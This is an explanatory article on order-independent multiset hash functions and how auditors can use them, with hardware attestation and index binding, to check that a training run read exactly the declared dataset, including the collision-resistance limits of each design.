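# Order-independent multiset hashing for checking declared training data, and its limits under memory-mapped access

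## What does an auditor compare, and why is an ordinary file hash not enough?

A multiset hash reduces a collection of records to one short value that does not depend on their order. Anyone who holds the value can update it to include a new record without rereading the others. Cryptographers designed such functions in the early 2000s to check computer memory. Since late 2025, two published systems have used them to check the data that a machine learning training run reads. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) checks datasets as they arrive in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of the arithmetic in training. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) produces signed evidence about how an operator trained or tested a large language model, and a multiset hash can represent the dataset in that evidence.

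The trainer trains the model and declares which data went into it, and the auditor checks that declaration. The papers mostly call them the "prover" and the "verifier". An auditor might be a regulator or a customer. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the auditor is a client who gives a company a dataset for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and wants to verify that the company used it.

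California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of their datasets, and the EU AI Act requires a data summary from providers of general-purpose models. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that AB 2013 does not assign enforcement to a particular agency or discuss auditing. It compares data disclosures to food labels, citing random samples taken by the US Food and Drug Administration in 1994, in which 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The paper also separates two questions for an auditor, whether the trainer used the disclosed data and whether the trainer used any other data. Hashing needs a stricter declaration than either law requires, because it works on the exact bytes of the data, which a summary does not include.

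*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines the problem formally. A trainer has trained on a dataset D\* but declares a different dataset D, because D\* breaks a rule. The trainer may have left out part of D or secretly added to it. The auditor could rerun the whole training process and compare the models, but a government that did this for every developer would spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. Choi and colleagues therefore look for statistical traces of the data in the model's saved states. They accept that any check that uses much less computation than retraining will almost certainly miss a false declaration that differs in only a few examples. A hash would detect even a difference that small, because changing one byte changes the result.

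The trainer declares a dataset, and someone the auditor trusts computes a short value from it, called the reference digest. The training run computes a second digest from the records it reads, and the auditor compares the two. In *Sentry*, the organisation that supplies the data computes and signs the reference digest. In *PAL\*M*, the auditor gets reference values from a "trusted authority". Either way, the auditor need not see the data, which matters because handing over the training set may be legally or commercially impossible (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023, *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*).

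### Digests, collisions and records

The short values come from a cryptographic hash function, an algorithm that turns a string of bits of any length into a string of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits whether the input is a sentence or the Pile, a text dataset of more than 800 gigabytes. The same input always gives the same digest. According to *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, an approved function should be one-way and collision resistant. One-way means that nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a digest chosen in advance. Collision resistant means that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest.

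Collisions must exist because there are far more possible inputs than 256-bit digests. Collision resistance describes how much work it takes to find two inputs that share a digest. IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function* gives the usual measure as half the digest length, which is about 128 bits for SHA-256, or on the order of 2^128 attempts. The measure is half the length because a searcher can use any two inputs whose digests match, rather than having to match a particular digest, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of attempts.

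The auditor needs collision resistance because a trainer who could find two datasets with the same digest could declare one and train on the other. A hash function can also lose this property over time. NIST's *Hash Functions* records that the institute deprecated SHA-1, an older function, in 2011 and disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013, citing a published attack and the growing feasibility of brute force. A reference digest may therefore need replacing during the life of a dataset if its hash function weakens.

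A file hash treats a dataset as one long string, while training code reads it as a collection of separate records. A record is one training example, as the exact bytes that go into the hash. When Gan and Ghodsi hash CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, a record is one image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 bytes. Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, on a collection of novels that they had first converted into tokens (fragments of words) and cut into sequences of 1,024. Each sequence is a record, so a record can end mid-sentence. The trainer and whoever computes the reference digest therefore have to agree on the form of the data as well as its content. A digest of the novels as plain text will not match a run that reads them as token sequences, even though the books are the same.

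The training records form a multiset, a collection in which order does not matter but the number of copies of each element does. For example, {A, A, B} is the same multiset as {A, B, A} but not as {A, B}. Copies matter because a model trained on a record a thousand times may well learn something different from a model trained on it once.

### Three records in two orders

Training code usually draws records from a dataset at random, a batch at a time, so that the order of the file does not bias the model. Chantasantitam and colleagues note that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, has built-in tools for this, and that the Hugging Face Transformers library samples at random by default. Two honest training runs on identical data will therefore normally read it in different orders.

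Ordinary hashing cannot handle that. SHA-256 cuts its input into blocks and processes them in sequence, mixing each block with the result so far. A hash chain does the same with whole records, appending each record to the previous digest and hashing the result. Suppose a dataset has three different records, A, B and C. Let h be the hash function, s a fixed starting value as long as a digest, and ‖ the joining of two strings end to end.

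- A run that reads A, B, C ends with h(h(h(s‖A)‖B)‖C).
- A run that reads C, A, B ends with h(h(h(s‖C)‖A)‖B).

The last step of the first run hashes a string that ends in C, and the last step of the second hashes a string that ends in B. If the results were equal, the two strings would be a collision in h. A hash is useful to the auditor because collisions are hard to find, so the two chains will almost certainly produce different hashes.

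A small example shows the same thing. Let the records be 3, 5 and 8, start from 0, and at each step multiply the running value by 10, add the record, and keep the remainder after division by 97. Reading 3, 5, 8 gives 3, then 35, then 67. Reading 8, 3, 5 gives 8, then 83, then 59. Plain addition gives 16 in both orders. Multiset hashes build on that idea, but they need more than plain addition because it is far too easy to find different records with the same sum.

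Three records have only six possible orders, so an auditor could list every acceptable digest. But the instruction dataset that Chantasantitam and colleagues use for fine-tuning has over 52,000 records, and the number of possible orders has more than 222,000 digits. With a chain, an honest trainer therefore fails the comparison almost every time, and the auditor learns nothing from the failure.

A hash chained over the records would come out the same each time if their order were fixed. Choi and colleagues fix the order for a different reason, to make it harder for a trainer to craft misleading examples. They derive a random seed from the dataset itself, and a public algorithm turns the seed into an order. But the reference digest would then match only one shuffle, and a supplier who signs a digest when publishing a dataset doesn't know how each customer will shuffle it. The problem is worse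 when the training set combines data from several suppliers, a case Gan and Ghodsi consider. Every batch may then hold records from all of the suppliers, while each supplier has signed a digest of only its own part.

A chain is the right tool when the auditor also wants to know the order. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the trainer writes a signed, append-only hash chain with an entry for each training step. Each entry covers the batch of data and the state of the model before and after the step, and randomly chosen steps are then replayed as a test. The chain records the history of one run and isn't meant to equal a value fixed beforehand.

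An ordinary hash is enough when the whole dataset fits into memory that no outsider can alter. The training code can then load the dataset, hash it once in file order, and shuffle it afterwards. Chantasantitam and colleagues do this for datasets that fit. Many do not fit, and common libraries then leave the file on disk and use memory mapping, which makes the file look like memory but loads parts of it only when the program reads them. The hash then has to be computed in whatever order those reads happen.

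### Who computes the second digest?

The trainer's own machine computes the digest of the training data, so a dishonest trainer could send back a copy of the reference digest without having read a single record. *Sentry* doesn't have this problem because the user who trains on the data is also the one who wants to know whether it is genuine. Gan and Ghodsi consider a third party who changes the data on its way to the user or on the user's disk, and they assume that the user runs the check honestly. An outside auditor can't assume that of a trainer, and so needs some evidence about the machine that computed the digest.

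A trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from everything else on the computer, can supply it. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes it as protecting the secrecy and integrity of code and data while a program runs, even if an attacker controls the operating system. Intel's SGX protects part of a single program, while newer designs such as Intel's TDX protect an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so existing training software can run inside without a rewrite. For a long time the protection covered only the main processor, which made it impractical to train large models entirely inside. Chantasantitam and colleagues use an NVIDIA H100, a GPU with its own protection. The disk remains outside the protected area, and whoever owns the machine controls it.

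Attestation is the procedure by which such an environment gives a remote party evidence of what it ran. The processor hashes the code and configuration it loads to produce a measurement. The program can add values of its own, which in *PAL\*M* include digests of the run's inputs and outputs, including the dataset. A hardware-protected key then signs the measurement and these values together as a report. The report also contains a challenge from the party that requested it, so that the trainer cannot pass off an old report as a new one. The auditor checks the signature, which traces back to the chip's manufacturer, and compares the measurement of the code with the value expected for the genuine program. If both checks pass, the auditor has reason to believe that this program, unaltered, computed the dataset digest. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*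 (2026) notes that the strength of this evidence depends on the particular hardware design, up-to-date reference values, and trust in the vendor.

It also depends on the cryptography. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name any affected algorithm, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the weaknesses affect the signatures that attestation relies on. They did say that NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, are not affected.

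If the code at both ends is trustworthy, an auditor can quickly check whether the two digests match. For the result to be reliable, the hash function must ignore order and still make it infeasible to find a second dataset with the same digest. Even a good hash doesn't settle what a match proves about the model. If someone had poisoned the dataset before the trainer declared it, planting examples to change how the model behaves, the run would still read exactly the declared records and the digests would match.

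## How does a hash that ignores order work?

Plain addition ignores order, but it makes collisions easy to find. A multiset hash avoids this problem by hashing each record separately before combining the results. A trainer trying to reach a particular total can still choose the records, but not the numbers that go into the total, because the hash function turns each record into a number that looks random.

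Bellare and Micciancio described this method in 1997, in *A New Paradigm for Collision-Free Hashing*, and called it "randomize-then-combine". They wanted a hash that its owner could update quickly, rather than one that ignored order. For example, someone who keeps one hash of all the files on a hard disk shouldn't have to reread the disk whenever one file changes. An ordinary hash doesn't allow this, because each step of the calculation depends on the one before. A tree of hashes does, but the owner has to store the whole tree, and Bellare and Micciancio wanted to keep only the final value. The only earlier function that achieved this needed a modular exponentiation (in effect, a long series of multiplications) for each block of data, while theirs needs only one multiplication or addition.

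The combining step uses a group, which is a set of values with an operation that combines any two of them into a value in the same set. The operation must be associative, one value must be neutral (combining with it changes nothing), and every value must have an inverse that cancels it. If the operation is also commutative, meaning that a ∘ b = b ∘ a, the order of the records doesn't affect the result. Addition of integers has all of these properties, but the totals keep growing. Modular arithmetic keeps the digest short by using only the remainder after division by a fixed number.

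### A digest modulo 101

Take multiplication modulo 101 as the operation. Because 101 is prime, the numbers from 1 to 100 form a commutative group. (Zero has to stay out, since it has no inverse and no further record could change a digest of 0.) Suppose that the hash function maps the records A, B and C to 17, 45 and 88. A run that reads them in that order starts from 1, the neutral value, and multiplies:

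- 1 × 17 = 17
- 17 × 45 = 765, which leaves 58
- 58 × 88 = 5,104, which leaves 54

A run that reads C, A, B gets 88, then 82, then 54 again. The other four orders also end at 54.

Suppose the owner of the dataset replaces B with a record D, whose hash is 12. Recomputing the digest from all three records, 17 × 12 leaves 2, and 2 × 88 leaves 75. The owner can also compute the new digest from the old one, without looking at A or C. The inverse of 45 is 9, because 45 × 9 = 405, which leaves 1. Multiplying the old digest, 54, by 9 removes B and leaves 82, the digest of A and C alone. Multiplying 82 by 12 adds D and leaves 75. This update takes the same amount of work however many other records the dataset has.

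Copies count as well. If B occurs twice, the calculation multiplies by 45 twice, and the digest changes from 54 to 6.

With only 100 possible digests, anyone could find a collision by hand. Chantasantitam and colleagues do the same calculation in *PAL\*M* with a 2,048-bit prime, which has 617 decimal digits.

### The definition from 2003

Bellare and Micciancio hashed ordered sequences of blocks. Clarke, Devadas and colleagues (2003), in *Incremental Multiset Hash Functions and Their Application to Memory Integrity Checking*, adapted the method to multisets so that a secure processor could check its external memory. In their definition, a multiset hash consists of a function H that computes digests, an operation + that combines two digests, and a test for whether two digests are equivalent. It has to meet three requirements:

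- **Compression.** H maps multisets of any finite size to about 2^m possible values, so the digest fits into roughly m bits.
- **Comparability.** Two digests of the same multiset always pass the equivalence test. The definition has to require this because H may use random numbers, and the same multiset can then have digests that look different.
- **Incrementality.** H(M ∪ M′) = H(M) + H(M′) for all multisets M and M′, where "equals" means that the two sides pass the test.

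The union here keeps every copy, so {A, B} ∪ {B, C} is {A, B, B, C}. The plus sign stands for whatever operation combines the digests, which is multiplication in the example modulo 101. If M′ contains a single record, the equation shows how to add that record to the running digest during training.

As Clarke and colleagues point out, a function that gave every multiset the same digest would meet all three requirements but be useless. They therefore add collision resistance, which comes in two strengths. A hash is multiset-collision resistant if nobody can feasibly find two different multisets with the same digest. It is set-collision resistant if nobody can feasibly find such a pair where at least one is a set, with no repeated records.

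Both versions consider only multisets of feasible size, because adding enough copies of one element eventually returns the digest to its earlier value. In the example, multiplying by the same number 100 times modulo 101 always leaves the starting value unchanged (by Fermat's little theorem), so 100 extra copies of B would leave the digest at 54. With a 2,048-bit prime p, this happens after p − 1 extra copies, far more than any dataset could hold.

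Maitin-Shepard, Tibouchi and Aranha (2016), in *Elliptic Curve Multiset Hash*, give a simpler and nearly equivalent definition. They require H to be a homomorphism, which means that combining two multisets and then hashing gives the same result as hashing them separately and combining the digests. They also allow negative numbers of copies, so the definition covers removing records as well as adding them. From this they derive that H is completely determined by the digests of single records:

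H(M) = the sum, over all records b, of M(b) × H({b})

where M(b) is the number of copies of b in M. So randomize-then-combine is more than one convenient recipe. Every function that satisfies this definition has that form, and a designer has only two things to choose, the group and the function that maps records into it.

### Why not XOR?

XOR is the obvious operation to use, and computers perform it very quickly. It compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. It is associative and commutative, and every string is its own inverse.

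That last property is a problem for multisets, because two copies of a record cancel out. In binary, the hashes 17, 45 and 88 are 0010001, 0101101 and 1011000, and their XOR is 1100100. If the dataset contains B three times instead of once, the XOR is still 1100100. XOR depends only on whether the number of copies is odd or even, so a dataset would have the same digest whether it contained one copy of a record or 1,001.

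Clarke and colleagues therefore include the total number of records in their XOR-based hash. This is enough if one of the two datasets has no duplicates. Suppose S has no duplicates, and each record's count in M is odd or even to match its count in S. Then M contains every record of S at least once, and any extra records make its total larger. But the count can fail if both datasets contain duplicates. {A, B, B} and {A, C, C} each have three records, and both XOR to the hash of A. This is why the XOR version is only set-collision resistant.

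XOR also has a weakness unrelated to copies. Bellare and Micciancio show how to construct a message with any chosen digest if the hash function is public. For a digest of k bits, they take at least k + 1 positions in the message and hash two candidate blocks for each. The choice at each position is a yes-or-no unknown, and each bit of the target digest gives one linear equation in those unknowns. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving such equations, then finds a suitable selection with probability at least one half. For a 256-bit digest, 514 hash computations are enough, while finding a collision in a good 256-bit hash takes on the order of 2^128.

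Clarke and colleagues prevent this by using a hash function with a secret key, so that an outsider can't compute the hashes that go into the equations. They also mask each digest with the hash of a fresh random number. Without the mask, someone who collected enough digests of known multisets could again use linear algebra to combine them into a collision.

### Addition, multiplication and vectors

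Their second function, MSet-Add-Hash, adds the hash values as large integers instead of XORing them. Clarke and colleagues describe XOR as binary addition without a carry. Because integer addition has the carry, repeated records don't cancel out, since 45 + 45 is 90 while 45 XOR 45 is 0. The function still needs the key and the mask, but not the total number of records.

MSet-Mu-Hash does the calculation from the example with a very large modulus. MSet-VAdd-Hash maps each record to a vector (a list of numbers) and adds the vectors position by position. Neither hash needs a secret key.

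A keyed hash suits a processor that checks its own memory, because the same chip computes both digests it compares. A dataset supplier who signs one reference digest for all customers would have to give each of them the key, and a dishonest customer could then use it to search for collisions. Both *Sentry* and *PAL\*M* use functions without a key.

The table compares the four functions with two others, LtHash and an elliptic-curve hash. In the formulas, h is a public hash function, hₖ is a hash function with secret key k, r is the random number for the mask, and m is roughly the length of one hash value in bits. The 0 and 1 inside hₖ keep the hash of the mask separate from the hashes of the records.

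| Function | Digest of M | Secret key | Collision resistance | Hardness assumption | Digest length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSet-XOR-Hash | hₖ(0, r) ⊕ ⨁ M(b)·hₖ(1, b), with the number of records mod 2^m, and r | Yes | Set | Pseudorandom function | About 3m bits |
| MSet-Add-Hash | hₖ(0, r) + Σ M(b)·hₖ(1, b) mod 2^m, with r | Yes | Multiset | Pseudorandom function | About 2m bits |
| MSet-Mu-Hash | ∏ h(b)^M(b) in a finite field with q elements | No | Multiset | Discrete logarithm | log₂ q bits |
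| MSet-VAdd-Hash | Σ M(b)·h(b) mod n, where h(b) is a vector of l numbers | No | Multiset | Shortest lattice vector | l × log₂ n bits, the longest of the four from 2003 |
| LtHash | Σ h(b) mod 2^16, where h(b) is a vector of 16-bit numbers | No | Two different sets | Shortest lattice vector | 2 KB in Facebook's version |
| Elliptic-curve hash | Σ M(b)·P(b), where P(b) is the curve point for b | No | Multiset | Discrete logarithm on the curve | One coordinate plus one bit |

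A pseudorandom function is a keyed function whose outputs nobody without the key can tell from random numbers. The discrete logarithm problem is to find the exponent x, given group elements g and y with g^x = y. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the shortest-vector problem is to find the smallest distance between any two of its points. The proofs for the keyless functions also treat h as an ideal function whose outputs are truly random.

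Bellare and Micciancio connect multiplying hash values to discrete logarithms, even though the formula contains no unknown exponent, through what they call the balance problem. The problem is to find two non-overlapping selections from a list of random group elements that combine to the same value. A collision between two datasets without duplicates solves it, because the shared records cancel out and the hashes of the remaining records in each dataset must combine to the same value. Bellare and Micciancio show that anyone who could solve the balance problem for multiplication could also compute discrete logarithms. With XOR, Gaussian elimination solves the balance problem easily, which is another way to see why XOR fails.

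### LtHash: many small sums

LtHash, the function that Gan and Ghodsi use in *Sentry*, also goes back to Bellare and Micciancio's paper. It maps each record to a vector and adds the vectors, much like MSet-VAdd-Hash. Bellare and Micciancio suggested around 500 components with a modulus of about 110 bits. Facebook's *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* describes a version now in use with much smaller components, 1,024 numbers of 16 bits each, which make a 2 KB digest. Facebook uses it to check that copies of a configuration database stay identical as updates pass between machines.

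To combine two digests, a program adds the numbers in matching positions and keeps each sum modulo 2^16, or 65,536. For example, (65,000, 12) + (1,000, 30) gives (464, 42), because 66,000 − 65,536 = 464. A power of two is a convenient modulus because the computer only has to drop the carry.

Gan and Ghodsi's digest is shorter, with 32 numbers stored in 64 bytes. Eight GPU threads add two digests together, each handling a 64-bit word that holds four of the numbers. If a thread added the two words directly, a carry from one number could spill into the next. Each thread therefore sets every other number to zero, adds the rest, and clears any overflow. It then does the same for the numbers it left out and merges the two results.

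The size of the components limits how well LtHash counts copies. In the extreme case, XOR, each component is a single bit, so two copies of a record cancel out. With 16-bit components, 65,536 copies of any record add up to zero in every position. Clarke and colleagues' general theorem on keyed additive hashes has a matching condition. It covers addition modulo any n, but requires every record in one of the two multisets to occur fewer than n times. According to the documentation of RunTime Machines' *lthash-rs* (2023), an independent implementation, LtHash is vulnerable to collisions between multisets. Facebook states collision resistance only for two distinct sets, which is weaker than set-collision resistance in the 2003 sense, where only one of the two has to be a set. Whether this limit on copies matters for a training run depends on whether the same input to the hash can occur tens of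 thousands of times.

### Adding points on a curve

Maitin-Shepard and colleagues use the same method with a different group, the points on an elliptic curve. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions (x, y) to an equation such as y² + xy = x³ + ax² + b. In cryptography, the coordinates come from a finite field, a finite number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Any two points on the curve can be added to get a third, and the order of the points makes no difference. The best known methods for computing discrete logarithms are much slower on a well-chosen curve than modulo a prime of the same length, so the digest can be shorter. By the paper's estimates, a digest of roughly 256 bits on a curve is as secure as one of 3,200 bits modulo a prime.

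To compute the digest, the program first turns each record into a string of bits with an ordinary hash function, which is BLAKE2 in Maitin-Shepard and colleagues' implementation. It then converts that string into a point on the curve. It can't use the string directly as x, because many values of x have no matching y. Instead, it uses a known method to calculate three candidates for x, at least one of which always works. The program then adds the point to the running total. Each x has at most two possible values of y, so the final digest needs only x and one bit to identify y.

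Chantasantitam and colleagues tested a simpler method, which repeatedly tries to map the value to a point on the curve until an attempt succeeds. The number of attempts depends on the record, so someone who can measure the running time may learn something about the data. The researchers therefore consider this method suitable only for public datasets. They chose multiplication for their main design because it is simple and many software libraries support it, but they note that any multiset hash would work.

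### Splitting the work

Incrementality also lets several machines share the hashing. In the example modulo 101, one machine could read A and B and get 58, while another reads C and gets 88. Multiplying the two results gives 54, as before. Neither machine needs the other's records or has to wait for the other's result, whereas each step in a hash chain depends on the result of the previous step.

Gan and Ghodsi take advantage of this on the GPU. They assign one thread to each sample in a batch, so that the GPU can hash the samples in parallel. They then add the digests in pairs and repeat with the sums until one digest remains, which takes ten rounds for a batch of 1,024 samples. They hash a model's weights in a similar way, starting with the smallest layers so that the program can add finished digests while it is still hashing the larger layers. With a Merkle tree, in which the position of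 each hash matters, their program has to wait until the digests of all layers are ready.

The same property also works for a training set that mixes records from several suppliers. Gan and Ghodsi label each sample with its source and keep a separate running sum for each supplier. Each final sum is the digest of that supplier's data, no matter how thoroughly the training code mixes the samples, and the user can check it against the supplier's signature.

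If S and T have no records in common, subtracting the LtHash of S from the LtHash of their union leaves the LtHash of T. Someone who holds a digest of the combined data can therefore remove one supplier's contribution without rereading the rest. If S and T share a record, adding their digests counts it twice, which is correct for a multiset but wrong for someone who removed duplicates while merging the datasets.

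### Index binding

Order does matter when hashing messages, because two messages with the same blocks in a different order should have different digests. Bellare and Micciancio therefore join each block to its position before hashing it, so that the hash function receives "position 1, block A" instead of just "block A". They write the position with a fixed number of bits, which makes it clear where the position ends and the block begins. Without the positions, they note, anyone could produce a collision by reordering the blocks.

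The hash still ignores order, but it now works on pairs of a position and an item. Maitin-Shepard and colleagues note that one can represent the list (b₁, …, bₙ) as the set {(1, b₁), …, (n, bₙ)} and hash that set. A program can process the pairs in any sequence and get the same digest, because each pair contains its own position.

Clarke and colleagues left position out of the hash because they wanted to hash unordered collections. Chantasantitam and colleagues include it for training data because the machine's owner could otherwise influence the order in which the model sees the records without being detected. They cite evidence that this order can affect properties of the model such as its fairness. Their training program picks records at random by number and requests them from the disk, which the owner controls. When the program asks for record 1, the owner could return record 2, then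 return record 1 when the program asks for record 2. The program would still read every record exactly once, so a multiset hash of the records alone would not change.

With index binding, the program hashes each record together with the record number it requested. Suppose the pairs (1, A), (2, B) and (3, C) hash to 17, 45 and 88, so that the reference digest is 54. If the disk swaps A and B, the program instead hashes (1, B) and (2, A), which have unrelated hashes, say 30 and 71. The product 30 × 71 × 88 leaves a remainder of 85, so the comparison fails. If the program requests record 3 first, the pairs are the same and the digest is still 54. Gan and Ghodsi likewise protect against reordering when they use LtHash, by joining each block of a model's weights to its block number.

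Index binding also makes duplicate records distinct. If A occurs at positions 1 and 4, then (1, A) and (4, A) are different pairs with different hashes. The declared dataset therefore becomes a set, even if it contains repeated records, and the copies can't cancel out, even with XOR. A run could still read the same pair more than once, so what it reads may be a multiset.

Updates work as before if positions stay the same. In Facebook's example, a database has "apple", "orange" and "banana" in rows 1 to 3. To change row 2 to "peach", the program subtracts the hash of (2, "orange") from the digest and adds the hash of (2, "peach"). Inserting a row at the top takes much more computation, because every later row moves down and its hash changes. The owner of a growing dataset can avoid most of this work by adding new records at the end. Bellare and Micciancio described collision-resistant hashing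 that supports insertion and deletion as an open problem.

An auditor also has to know which kind of digest the supplier published, because a digest of the records alone won't match a digest of (position, record) pairs, even if the data is identical. With index binding, the supplier and the training program must number the records the same way. If one counts from 0 and the other from 1, every record is paired with a different position, and a run that used the declared data fails the check.

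## How hard is it to find two datasets with the same digest?

A trainer who wants to pass the check with other data needs a second dataset whose digest equals the reference digest. Such datasets exist, so the check's security depends on how much work it takes to find one. Nobody has proved unconditionally that this is hard for any multiset hash. Cryptographers instead prove that finding a collision, meaning two datasets with the same digest, is hard if a well-studied mathematical problem is hard.

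### What a security reduction shows

The proof is a reduction, which means it shows how to turn any program that finds collisions into one that solves the hard problem. A fast collision finder would therefore give mathematicians a fast way to solve that problem. If they have searched for decades without finding a fast way, a fast collision finder probably doesn't exist either.

For the multiplicative and elliptic-curve hashes, the hard problem is the discrete logarithm: given g and y, find the x for which g^x = y. In a group with a prime number ρ of elements, the argument runs roughly like this:

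1. The second program starts the collision finder and answers its requests for the hash values of records. For each new record it picks a random number r and tosses a coin. On heads it returns g^r, and on tails y × g^r. Both are random group elements, so the answers don't reveal the coin tosses.
2. The collision finder produces two different datasets with the same digest. Since y = g^x, every hash value is g raised to the power r or r + x. The digests are products of these values, so the exponents in each dataset must add up to the same total modulo ρ.
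3. That gives an equation in which x is the only unknown. If it were 4 + 3x = 0 modulo 11, for example, x would be 6.

x cancels out of the equation at most half the time, and the attempt then fails. The second program therefore succeeds at least half as often as the collision finder. Maitin-Shepard and colleagues prove a similar bound for their hash, with the same factor of one half and a little extra work for each hash value. Because the reduction loses so little, a designer can choose the group size based only on how hard discrete logarithms are to compute. A reduction that multiplied the running time by a billion would require a larger group.

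The argument doesn't depend on how the collision finder works. Bellare and Micciancio see this as the strength of such a proof, because designers don't have to think of every possible attack in advance.

### The random-oracle model

In step 1, the second program could make up the hash values only because the proof treats h as a random oracle, an imaginary function chosen at random from all possible functions. Everyone, including the attacker, can learn about this function only by submitting inputs and seeing the outputs. SHA-256 is a fixed, public algorithm, so anyone can also study its code for patterns. A proof in the random-oracle model doesn't rule out an attack that exploits the inner workings of SHA-256.

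Bellare and Micciancio note that their proofs need much more from h than collision resistance, though collision resistance seemed to them to be enough in practice. It is necessary whatever group the hash uses, because a trainer who found two records with the same value under h could swap one for the other without changing the digest.

*The Birthday Problem and the Birthday Person Problem* (2026) estimates that an even chance of finding a collision takes about 2^64 hash computations for MD5, an older function with a 128-bit digest, and 2^128 for SHA-256. Researchers have found MD5 collisions in practice. SHA-256 puts each block of input through 64 steps, and cryptanalysts test it by attacking versions with fewer steps. *Free State Words, Claws and Lists* (2026) presents a collision attack on 39 steps that needs one mebibyte of memory. The attack does not work on the full function, which *PAL\*M*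 uses for its multiset hash.

The standard proof also assumes that the outputs of h spread evenly over the whole group. SHA-256 returns 256 bits, so a program that works modulo a 2,048-bit prime has to expand them. Maitin-Shepard and colleagues spend much of their paper on the corresponding step for curves, and prove that a somewhat uneven spread is good enough there. Chantasantitam and colleagues name SHA-256 and the length of their prime, but do not describe how they expand the output.

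### A fixed target doesn't help the auditor

The reference digest exists before the run, so the trainer has to match that one value. Cryptographers call this a second-preimage attack. Against an ordinary hash, it is far harder than finding any two inputs that match. For SHA-256, the general method takes about 2^256 attempts instead of 2^128.

Maitin-Shepard and colleagues conclude that for any multiset hash that fits their definition, a second preimage is no harder to find than a collision. Suppose X and Y are different multisets with the same digest. Adding X to a dataset and subtracting Y then gives a different dataset with the same digest as the original. The subtraction always works because their definition allows negative numbers of copies. An auditor should therefore judge a multiset hash by how hard it is to find a collision, even though the declared dataset is fixed.

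### How long does the digest have to be?

Clarke and colleagues define a hash as collision resistant if, for any number c, an efficient attacker's chance of finding a collision falls below m^−c once the digest length m is large enough. Proofs that use this definition don't establish how long a digest must be, or whether 2,048 bits is enough. Designers instead choose a length that gives 128-bit security, meaning that the fastest known algorithm for the underlying problem would need about 2^128 steps.

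The fastest known algorithm against the multiplicative hash is the number field sieve, which computes discrete logarithms modulo a prime. With a 2,048-bit prime, a search that hashed datasets until two digests matched would take around 2^1024 attempts, and the sieve needs only a tiny fraction of that. In 2016, Maitin-Shepard and colleagues gave the usual estimate that 128-bit security requires a prime of about 3,200 bits. Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network, uses 3,072 bits in MuHash, its digest of all unspent coins.

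*PAL\*M* uses a shorter prime, of 2,048 bits, and doesn't give a corresponding security level. NIST's guidance equates 2,048 bits with about 112-bit security and 3,072 bits with 128-bit security. By that measure, finding a collision in *PAL\*M*'s hash would take about 65,000 times less work than at 128-bit security, but still around 5 × 10^33 steps.

On a well-chosen elliptic curve, no known method is faster than the general search, so 256 bits are enough for 128-bit security. Maitin-Shepard and colleagues chose curves over binary fields because their arithmetic is fast on modern processors. The cryptographer Igor Semaev had claimed that discrete logarithms on such curves are easier to compute than people had believed, but he relied on unproven assumptions, and the evidence available in 2016 was against them. Maitin-Shepard and colleagues write that even if he were right, his method would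 be slower than the general search on curves of up to about 300 bits, and theirs has 254 bits. Chantasantitam and colleagues tested NIST's P-256, which is not a binary curve, so Semaev's claim does not apply to it.

The proof for vector addition relies on a result by the computer scientist Miklós Ajtai. A hash function produces random cases of the underlying problem, so the problem must be hard in most cases, not just in rare ones. Ajtai showed that random cases of a certain problem about adding vectors are as hard as the worst cases of approximating the shortest vector in a lattice. Clarke and colleagues apply this to an m-bit digest made of √m numbers with √m bits each. A 2 KB digest (16,384 bits) would then hold 128 numbers of 128 bits. Facebook's LtHash is also 2 KB but holds 1,024 numbers of 16 bits. Ajtai's result is a reason to trust the general design, but a security level for these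 particular sizes has to be based on how much computation the best known attacks need.

### Sums are weaker than they look

Without a key, XOR gives no security, however long the digest is. Addition modulo a large number is better, but the digest has to be much longer than 256 bits.

An attacker gets a new total from every selection of records when the digest is a sum, whereas an ordinary hash gives only one digest per input. The number of candidates therefore grows exponentially with the number of records hashed. Wagner studied the XOR version of this problem in *A Generalized Birthday Problem* (2002), where the task is to choose one value from each of several lists of n-bit values so that the chosen values XOR to zero. With two lists, this is the birthday problem, which takes about 2^(n/2) steps. Wagner solved it for four lists in about 2^(n/3) steps, and found an even faster algorithm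 for when the number of lists is unlimited.

Maitin-Shepard and colleagues report that a set hash that adds n-bit values has roughly 2√n bits of security. A 256-bit sum has 32-bit security, so finding two datasets with the same digest takes about four billion steps, which a laptop can do. For 128-bit security, n has to be 4,096.

They derived the formula on the assumption that Wagner's algorithm is the best possible, which no longer holds for one important case. Tang, Sun and Gong (2025) published a faster collision attack on what they call ID-based incremental hashing, the 1997 design in which each block carries its position. The attack cuts the running time from about 2^(2√n) to about √n × 2^√(2n). For iSHAKE256, an incremental hash built from the SHA-3 family, it lowers the security bound from 2^256 to 2^189. If one ignores constant factors, a 4,096-bit digest has about 97-bit security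 under the new formula, and restoring 128-bit security takes about 7,400 bits. Binding each record to its index prevents undetected swaps, but it doesn't protect a sum against this kind of search.

These algorithms need a lot of memory as well as time, because they store huge lists. Ding, Tang and colleagues (2026) examine how much memory Wagner's method needs, and list LtHash, iSHAKE and AdHash (Bellare and Micciancio's hash that adds values modulo one large number) among the hashes it applies to. This doesn't make LtHash insecure, but a designer has to choose the length with this method in mind.

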